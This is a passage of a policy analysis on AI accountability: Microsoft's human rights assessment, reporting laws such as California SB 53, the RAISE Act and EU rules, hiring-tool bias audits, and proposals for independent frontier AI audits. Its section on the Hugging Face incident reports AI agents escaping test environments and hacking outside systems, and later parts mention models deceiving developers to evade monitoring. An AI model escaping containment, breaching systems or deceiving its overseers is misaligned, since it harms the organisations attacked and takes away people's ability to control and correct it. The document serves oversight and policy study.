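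Microsoft commissioned *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023) after shareholders proposed a resolution in 2021 about its sales to government agencies, including the police and immigration authorities. The shareholders were concerned about harm to Black, Indigenous and other minority communities, and withdrew the resolution when Microsoft agreed to the assessment. A team from the law firm Foley Hoag carried it out between March 2022 and April 2023.

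The assessors studied Microsoft's policies and public information, and interviewed more than 50 people, including eleven senior Microsoft executives. The others came from 35 outside organisations or had similar expertise, and included civil rights advocates, investors and three former government officials. The assessors did not read Microsoft's contracts with particular agencies, because the contracts were confidential and too numerous. This kind of evidence can show what could go wrong and why, but not how often police officers misuse a system.

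The assessment is strong evidence that such misuse was foreseeable, because the assessors wrote that the technologies "could be, and likely have already been, abused by law enforcement".

### Microsoft's share of responsibility

The assessors found no case in which Microsoft itself caused harm. They judged how closely the company was connected to harm by the police according to how much it had shaped each product.

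They first considered Azure as a general platform on which police departments build or run their own software. They compared Microsoft to a supplier of building materials, who does not control whether the customer builds a warehouse or a detention camp. They concluded that Microsoft was "at most" directly linked to any abuse, and saw good arguments against even that. But they accepted that Azure makes sophisticated surveillance possible for agencies that could not have built the technology themselves. They advised Microsoft to try to reduce the harm whichever argument was right.

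Other companies and agencies build police apps on Azure. One, Coptivity, is a voice assistant that lets an officer on patrol ask about a driver's criminal and mental health background. The assessors saw no need to assign Microsoft a formal level of responsibility for such apps, since outside developers make them independently. Coptivity fits that description poorly, however, because staff of the San Diego County Sheriff's Department created it at a Microsoft software event.

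The assessors took a stricter view of the Domain Awareness System, which Microsoft developed with the New York police. It combines live camera feeds, licence-plate data, emergency calls and arrest records. The agreement entitled the police to 30% of the revenue from sales to other customers. Because Microsoft had helped design the system for police work, the assessors judged that the company would be directly linked to any systematic abuse the system made possible.

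The assessors did not conclude that Microsoft contributed to such abuse, but called the question "a close one". The answer matters because, under the UN principles, a company that contributes to harm should help to put it right, for example through compensation, while a company that is only directly linked to it does not have to. They suggested that Microsoft consider supporting remedies voluntarily.

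The assessors used two examples from UN guidance to distinguish contributing to a harm from being directly linked to it. A company that builds or maintains a detention camp where inmates allegedly suffer inhumane treatment may contribute to the harm. A bank may be only directly linked to the harm if it lends to a business that then evicts communities in breach of agreed standards. The assessors thought the New York system was closer to the loan because its purpose was public safety, whereas the camp's was "nefarious". But the camp example, as they quote it, does not mention the builder's purpose. Microsoft also supplied a custom design, which looks more like building the camp than making the loan.

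### Objections to the assessment

The most detailed criticism is Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. Open MIC, which works with shareholders on technology companies, had helped develop the original resolution, and the assessors interviewed the group. Open MIC supports the assessors' recommendations but disputes their reasoning.

It mainly criticizes them for ignoring the UN human rights office's B-Tech guidance for technology companies. According to that guidance, a company can contribute to harm through the way customers use its products. Relevant factors include whether the company made the harm possible, whether it encouraged harmful use, and whether it knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing.

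Microsoft's role in designing the New York system would count towards the first factor. The assessors themselves wrote that Microsoft was aware of systematic and severe abuses in policing, which bears on the knowledge factor. But Microsoft had banned US police from using its facial recognition service and had other policies against misuse, and the assessors saw no sign that it had encouraged abuse. The guidance makes a finding of contribution easier to defend but not inevitable, so Open MIC has good reason to say the assessors should have worked through the factors.

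Open MIC also rejects the comparison with building materials, because digital services create risks that ordinary goods do not. A simpler reason to doubt the comparison is that a brick supplier has no control over the bricks after delivery. Microsoft's actions in September 2025 showed that it was still running the service years after the sale and could turn part of it off.

Another of the assessors' arguments for keeping police customers was that a competitor with less concern for human rights might take Microsoft's place if it withdrew. Unit 8200's reported plan to move its data to Amazon suggests that customers can find another supplier. But a company's ability to prevent future harm is separate from its responsibility for harm its service has already helped cause.

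### What Microsoft left out of the assessment

The shareholders had also asked about sales to the US military. Microsoft's executives argued that including these sales would make the assessment too broad, and the assessors left them out. Many of the campaigners behind the resolution objected, and some warned that foreign governments could use Microsoft's military products to commit atrocities.

Some organisations also told the assessors about reports that Israeli law enforcement was using Azure and Microsoft surveillance technology. The assessors recorded this as an international example outside their subject. A report that Microsoft paid for therefore mentioned concerns about Azure and surveillance in Israel two years before the Guardian published its report. The example did not concern Unit 8200 or stored phone calls, so it does not show that Microsoft knew of that case.

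If the Guardian is right that Microsoft's engineers worked with Unit 8200 to adapt Azure to its needs, then by the assessors' reasoning the project would be closer to the New York police system than to a general platform. Microsoft would be at least directly linked to the surveillance, and whether it contributed would again be a close question.

Some of the recommendations from 2023 might have helped. The assessors suggested adding human rights options to the online form employees use to report ethical concerns, opening a dedicated channel for outside groups to report harm, and separately assessing Microsoft's military business. In autumn 2025, after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a new section of its reporting portal for concerns about technology. That section is for employees, so a Palestinian who suspected that Azure held recordings of their calls could not use it.

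## Reports and audits required by law

Microsoft set the questions for its Israeli reviews and decided which answers to publish. A law can take those decisions away from a company, but only if it covers that company and the harm in question. By December 2026, such laws applied to developers of the most powerful models, very large online platforms, and employers in New York City that use automated hiring tools.

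### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places the most demanding requirements on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that covers its intended uses, any restrictions on use, the results of their risk assessments, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include this information in a system card instead of publishing a separate report.

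A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
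- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes most of the misuse in companies' threat reports. The man who tracked down his former partner with the people-finding app injured one person, which is too few to qualify. More victims would not be enough on their own. If a gunman planned an attack with a chatbot and shot 60 people, the attack would still fall outside the definition, because he did the shooting himself and used an ordinary weapon. The Malian surveillance platform also falls outside it, despite its scale.

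SB 53 therefore doesn't require OpenAI to tell the police about a user who seems to be planning a shooting. OpenAI's referrals follow the company's own rules, which it can change.

### What only officials see

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

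The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people. The second and third are loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, either of which counts if it injures even one person. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone who steals a model's weights and injures a person with the model could trigger a report, but a paying customer who injures a person with it usually would not.

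The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. Large developers also send the state regular, confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, but its totals will be anonymised, so readers may not learn which companies were involved.

Secrecy is reasonable here because a detailed account of how someone got past a safeguard could help the next attacker. But it also means a developer's report to the state does not warn the people in danger or other companies that serve the same customer.

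Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public. The former partner could use the portal, but her case would not meet the definition of an incident.

Parts of SB 53 could help an injured person in a later lawsuit. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under the law must describe and justify the redaction where it can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

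The penalties also apply to developers that break their own frameworks. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also encourages developers to word them cautiously. A developer can break a promise to test every model for ten weeks, but probably not a promise of "appropriate" testing.

### New York's faster deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely copies California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished.

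The law exempts companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, so the people-finding firm has no duties under it, even though it is the company best placed to notice a stalker.

If an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to the governor's signing memorandum quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). For open-weight models, those limits could be severe, because the developer may first hear of an incident from the news.

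New York will publish its first anonymised totals in 2028. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that injured people cannot sue under the act.

### The EU's lower threshold for incidents

The EU AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

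The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The definition in California's SB 53 has no equivalent of harmful manipulation, so Anthropic probably tests for influence campaigns more because of the EU code than because of SB 53.

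Developers that sign the code send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only when publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. They also agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

The EU's threshold for a serious incident is much lower than California's. Under Article 3, a single death or serious harm to one person's health is enough, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. The attack on the former partner might qualify if the model helped the man find her. But the model's developer would have to learn of the attack first, and Article 55 does not apply to the app firm, which did not build the model.

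| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits and frameworks January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Harm from misuse that a developer must report | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, with limits on what the model did | Same | Essentially the same | One death or serious harm to one person may be enough |
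| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code asks for outside evaluators |

### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident tested whether the reporting rules worked, although no third party triggered the harm.

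*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) doubt that the AI Act clearly required even that report, because the hack caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

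OpenAI also published its own account of the hack and allowed an outside investigation, so the public learned a lot even though the law did not clearly require disclosure. Other incidents came out more slowly. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company took a month to tell the government, which it did by writing to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google disclosed this almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

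A shorter deadline of 72 hours would not have solved this problem, because companies may have had no duty to report the escapes. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the escapes so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three state laws.

The AI Office's response shows that a legal duty to report also lets a regulator reject a report that leaves out important facts, and investigate. When a voluntary report has the same gaps, readers can complain, but the company doesn't have to answer.

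### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with harm by users. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess "actual or foreseeable" harm at least once a year, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and negative effects on elections, children and people's physical and mental health. They must consider deliberate manipulation of their services. The assessment also covers harm to people who have never used the platform, such as a woman whose former partner posts her address.

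They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The Commission cited this duty when it investigated X over sexualised images made with Grok.

Every year, an outside auditor examines whether the platform has met its duties. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must respond to any recommendations within a month. It must publish the audit, its risk assessment and its response within three months of receiving the audit.

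These audits count as independent because the platform does not control the findings, though they do not meet Deb Raji's stricter standard, under which auditors have no contract with the platform. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024), Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues also distinguish contracted auditors from those without contracts. They warn that contracted auditors may cater to their clients and that platforms could use their market power against auditors.

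The first audits came out in late 2024, more than a year after the first risk assessments. Their conclusions are about compliance, so they do not show how many people the platforms' users harmed. For example, a platform could get a positive conclusion for a careful assessment that found widespread stalking. It could also get a negative one for failing to document a small risk.

The overall opinion is even less informative about misuse, because one negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform with good protection against stalkers could get a negative opinion because of a fault in its advertisement archive. The conclusions on Article 34 and on Article 35, which requires measures to reduce the risks, are more informative about harm by users.

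Auditors may decline to give a conclusion if they explain why, and in the first round some did so for duties that the Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, since an auditor may not want to prejudge a regulator's decision, but it leaves gaps in the public record where someone already suspects a problem.

Platforms may also remove confidential information and details that could weaken security or harm users from the published documents. They must send regulators the full versions and explain the removals. The Commission may therefore have information that the public does not, such as how well a system for detecting stalkers works.

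### An AI company's report under the same act

The Digital Services Act also requires smaller services to report on how they moderate content, using standard templates. Anthropic published such a report in February 2026, covering May to December 2025. Its figures include only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act. Anthropic says the templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

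The templates were meant to make companies' reports comparable, but lawmakers wrote the rules mainly for services where people post content that others can see. A social network's moderators can remove a threatening post, whereas a chatbot may help someone write a threat in private that he then sends by text message. Readers also cannot use Anthropic's EU report to calculate what share of its banned accounts were in Europe, because the report covers only part of one product and different months from the company's half-yearly ban counts.

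### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to deployers, specifically employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. In a report by the tool's developer, the employer would be the third party and the applicants would be the people affected.

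The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and of different races and ethnicities:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men for interview, or 20%, and 120 of 800 women, or 15%. The impact ratio for women is 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75. In employment discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it, though it may still violate other discrimination laws.

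An audit can sometimes combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide one employer's practices. Suppose ten employers have equal numbers of applicants, and the tool selects 20% of men at each. It selects 19% of women at nine of them and 10% at the tenth, where managers have set it to favour people without career breaks. The combined impact ratio is about 0.9, but the tenth employer's ratio is 0.5.

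### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates about the use of a tool.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or be used to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges whether its own use fits that description. An employer that has not published an audit might not be using such a tool at all, might be using one but giving more weight to a recruiter's opinion, or might be breaking the law. Nobody can tell which from the employer's website.

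Wright and colleagues found 18 audits among 391 employers, but they had no way to determine how many of those employers the law covered, so the compliance rate could be high or low. If the law covered 5% of them, about 20 should have published an audit, and roughly 90% of those did. If it covered 60%, about 235 should have published one, and only 8% did.

The same discretion may have affected the results. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fair, but an employer with a poor result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, or to stop using the tool. The audits are therefore weak evidence of how biased hiring tools are in general.

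The city could have used its powers to find out more. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in the two years to June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

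The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. One company may account for several of these, and some employers may have a good explanation. Even so, the gap suggests that the department was missing problems that a more careful review could find.

Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants usually don't know that a tool scored them, especially if the employer never posted the notice. The former partner in the people-finding example likewise can't complain about a search she doesn't know about.

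### New information and formal compliance

Despite its faults, Local Law 144 produced rates of an outcome in real use, with both the number selected and the number considered. The developers' ban counts and system cards lack such rates. A rejected applicant's lawyer could compare a published ratio with the employer's own hiring records. The law produced these rates by specifying a calculation, but it let employers decide whether to do it, so the results do not cover the whole city.

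Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which platforms are large enough for the strictest rules, so a missing audit from one of them is a clear breach. But the act does not require a measure such as the number of stalking victims per million users, so a platform can publish hundreds of pages without giving a rate.

The public documents required by SB 53 have added less. The largest developers were already publishing system cards, and much of the information in a transparency report, such as the languages a model supports, has little to do with harm. The law's main additions are confidential reports and penalties for developers that make false statements or violate their own frameworks. Its effect may be greater on developers that published little before, such as xAI.

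*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the design of SB 53. Because AI changes quickly, lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That is a large reservation, because lawmakers needed evidence like the 2026 escapes, and the law did not clearly require companies to report any of them.

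### Mandatory audits of developers

A draft of California's SB 53 would have required outside auditors to check each year, from 2030, whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The 2030 start was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

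*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The requirement starts in January 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so nobody yet knows how thorough these audits will be.

California is moving in the same direction. In November, the governor proposed state baseline standards, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are recommendations and have no legal force. The governor had already signed two bills that prepare for such a system. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state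 register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

An audit required by law checks only whether a developer has met specific duties. The auditor of a developer in Illinois will check whether the company follows its framework for catastrophic risks. The auditor could correctly report full compliance even if the developer has never considered whether customers use its model to find people who are hiding from them.

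## Independent audits with access to confidential information

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader audit than the compliance check that Illinois will require. Outsiders would see confidential records and examine the whole company. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. It launched in January alongside the paper.

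### What the auditors would examine

Under the proposal, outside experts would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true. They would also judge the developer's systems and practices against laws, industry practice and its own policies. For both tasks, they would have deep but secure access to information that the developer does not publish.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Misuse includes fraud, violent crime and sexual images made without consent, without the 50-victim threshold in California's law. An audit of a model's developer could therefore consider the case of the man who used the people-finding app to trace his former partner.

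Brundage and colleagues' proposal leaves out companies that only build on other developers' models, so the app firm, which is best placed to notice a stalker, would not be audited. They argue that a safer model improves every app built on it, and that nobody can fully trust an audit of an app without an audit of the model underneath. The proposal also concentrates on models whose weights are not public.

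Auditors would examine the organisation because they could assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. A developer usually runs many versions at once, so its best-known model may be well protected while a business customer uses one with looser filters. Settings can also change after a test, as they did when Anthropic cut its blocks on biology requests. A user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests across several conversations or accounts. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without an account that the company could ban.

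Safeguards also depend on staff. Even when a classifier correctly flags a dangerous user, a hurried reviewer may dismiss the flag. Auditors would therefore study who makes decisions, what incentives they have, and how the company responds to incidents.

### The four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

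| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the option to switch off filters; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Partial view of the models' inner workings; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Full access to models and training data; internal messages on safety; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
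| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Level 3 access, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At Level 1, an auditor could pose as a stalker and see whether the model helps, with its filters on and off. This level resembles the outside tests AI companies already allow (Fortune, 2026). Such an audit would reveal almost nothing about real users, because the auditor would take most of the company's statements on trust.

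At Level 2, the auditor could find out how staff handled past cases of misuse and whether they followed the company's rules. The auditor would also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. The audit could still miss deliberate concealment and problems outside the samples. The access listed for this level does not explicitly include customers' conversations, so an auditor who wanted to measure undetected misuse would have to negotiate access to them.

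A Level 3 auditor, with authority to examine anything, should be able to settle that. The auditor could repeat the same measurement over several years to see whether the company missed more misuse after loosening a filter. Internal messages might also show that managers had been warned about a dangerous customer and kept the account open.

Level 4 is meant to catch companies that try to deceive their auditors. Tamper-evident logs would make it hard to delete an embarrassing case before the auditor draws a sample. Hardware checks could expose a company that secretly runs a version of the model without safeguards for a favoured customer.

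The higher levels give more confidence that the records are complete and genuine, but even genuine records may not show what a user intended.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think Level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment begins soon.

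### Independence, monitoring and publication

Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Their firm should not depend heavily on one client or sell consulting to the companies it audits, and its fee could not depend on the audit's result. At Level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. The two lower levels allow the company to pay, so they would not meet Deb Raji's stricter standard that auditors have no contract with the company.

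The auditors would reassess the parts of the company that change faster more often. They might examine its safety culture once or twice a year, review its decisions after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor fast-changing things such as filter settings and patterns of use. They would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions change.

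The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. These rules would fill several of the gaps that the *Audit Cards* study found in published tests, but they would not require the public summary to give a rate of misuse or an estimate of missed cases.

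### A worked audit of a claim about misuse

Suppose a developer with ten million active accounts says, "We detect and stop most serious misuse." The auditor first has to define the terms. Serious misuse could mean that a user sought help with harming another person, and "most" could mean more than half of the accounts where this happened in the past year. The developer detects a case if it bans the account for it, and stops it if the ban comes before the user gets the help.

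The auditor would need:

- files on banned accounts, with dates
- reviewers' decisions on accounts that they cleared after a flag
- conversations from accounts that nobody flagged
- cases that staff considered referring to the police but did not
- resellers' logs showing who used which login
- complaints from people who say a user harmed them

The auditor checks that the company's list of accounts is complete by comparing its length with an independent source, such as billing records, and then draws a random sample from it. If the company chose the accounts, it could leave out awkward ones. Two reviewers read each sampled account without knowing what the company decided, and a third settles disagreements.

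| Group | Accounts | Accounts sampled | Serious misuse in sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 8,000 | 400 | 360 | 7,200 |
| Flagged, then cleared | 12,000 | 600 | 30 | 600 |
| Never flagged | 9,980,000 | 40,000 | 20 | 4,990 |

The share of serious misuse that the company detected is

correct bans ÷ all accounts with serious misuse

or 7,200 ÷ 12,790, which is 56%. The sample also supplies the rate that ban counts lack: about 1.3 accounts in every 1,000 involved serious misuse.

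The largest uncertainty comes from the unflagged accounts, where the reviewers found only 20 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the total in that group is about 3,050 to 7,710, which means the company detected between 46% and 66% of serious misuse. The evidence favours the claim that the company detected most serious misuse but does not establish it. If the auditor read 160,000 unflagged accounts and found misuse at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 51% to 61%, which would support the claim.

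The claim about stopping misuse is weaker. Suppose 90 of the 360 correct bans in the sample came after the user had received the help. The company would then have stopped about 5,400 of the 12,790 cases in time, or 42%.

An auditor who read only the files on the 8,000 banned accounts would learn that 90% of the bans were correct. That would be useful to users who fear a wrongful ban, but it would not show how much serious misuse the company missed. The files would be the same whether the company had missed 800 cases and detected 90% of serious misuse, or missed 72,000 and detected 9%.

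The other records have narrower uses. The auditor could sample 200 cases that staff did not refer to the police. If 10 of them met the company's own test for a referral, the auditor could report an error rate of about 5% among unreferred cases. Resellers' logs could show whether someone banned on one login came back on another. The developer may be unable to supply those logs unless its contracts require resellers to keep and share them.

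Reviewers will also miss cases, because some harmful requests look innocent. If they recognise only half the serious misuse in unflagged accounts, the 20 cases they found represent about 40, and the share detected falls from 56% to about 40%. The auditor can measure how often reviewers miss misuse by secretly adding known cases to the accounts they review. Complaints from people who were harmed provide another check, since they don't depend on what the user typed.

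A random sample will often miss very rare harms. If one customer in 100,000 is trying to track down a former partner, a random sample of 40,000 customers will include no such person about two times in three. The auditor could instead read a larger share of accounts with warning signs, such as repeated searches for one name, and weight the results. If the auditor reads one in ten of these accounts, each case found counts as ten.

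### What auditors say they lack

Auditors often cannot get such records. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, including Deb Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for audits of face recognition, was the first broad study of the field. It surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and included interviews with leaders in the field.

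Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 18 lacked access to reports of harm after release, and 17 lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions. Half of the auditors with no contract and 58% of hired auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, but none of the companies' own auditors did. These groups were very small, with at most 16 hired auditors and 11 without a contract.

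Access did not guarantee that companies would act on an audit. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that were never made, and 65% said companies would not commit to a deadline for fixing problems. Only four of the 43 auditors supplied any audit results when asked for links to their work, and several blamed confidentiality agreements.

Many auditors did not look for misuse. Only about half assessed whether people could report harm, and fewer than 40% tested whether a system could withstand hostile use. Most respondents were American, and the study predates ChatGPT, so the percentages may not describe today's auditors. Some interviewees had seen companies avoid audits because findings could create legal liability, the same incentive Ramakrishnan describes.

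### Evidence from other industries

Pollution control, car inspection and factory audits offer better evidence on auditor independence than AI does. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did.

Other studies in the review had similar findings. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Rotating auditors might help, but the evidence is mixed, partly because a new auditor has to learn how the company works.

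Auditors' access to information matters as much as their payment. One study found that audits by the accounting firm PwC omitted major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. This is a good reason for an AI company's auditors to draw their own sample of conversations. Similarly, unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about care quality than announced ones.

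Raji and colleagues suggest a national system through which outsiders could report harm from algorithms, so that auditors know where to look. In nursing homes, complaints predicted how well a home would do at its next inspection. Raji and colleagues warn, however, that some communities complain less than others.

Auditors also need a shared standard. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed on how to apply the health code 60% of the time. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Reviewers of chatbot conversations would probably need similar training, since threats in conversations may be harder to judge than kitchen conditions.

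### What outside evaluators could see by late 2026

At the start of 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Those given access before a release rarely had more than a few weeks. A few evaluators had more access. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and could judge whether the cuts in the public version were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first Level 1 audits. They found little outside assessment of how companies detect abuse across their platforms.

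The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported in September that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome outside evaluators into their companies. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such work. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* cites an October Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

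OpenAI's programme includes METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months inside the company, investigating whether its models secretly work against their developers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research complained in December that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation. Even with all the access it expected, Apollo would be studying the models' behaviour and not the people who misuse them.

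Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

No public account of these arrangements describes an audit that sampled unflagged conversations or estimated how much misuse a developer missed after release. The EU's yearly audits cover large platforms already in use, but they judge compliance with legal duties. No outside auditor therefore appears to have published the worked example's central measurement for an AI developer yet.

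### Objections and replies

Such an audit would be expensive. At five minutes per account, reading 40,000 unflagged accounts would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and reading 160,000 would take about eight years. A $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a developer that just reaches California's $500 million threshold. But Brundage and colleagues accept that small companies might abandon products if they had to pay for an audit. They expect automation to reduce the cost, and a lower level of assurance would also be cheaper. AI could do a first reading of the conversations, as long as people checked a sample of those it dismissed.

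Privacy is a harder problem, because almost all of the 40,000 unflagged users would be innocent. The company could replace each name with a code, so that repeated searches for one person remained visible, and let a few vetted auditors read the conversations on its premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise sensitive material, though a summary might omit the detail that reveals a stalker. Software that lets auditors test a system without seeing its secrets has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

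An independent audit does not help if the company refuses to open customers' files, as Microsoft did in its reviews concerning Israel, or keeps no record of what customers type. The auditor could then report only that nobody can verify the company's claim.

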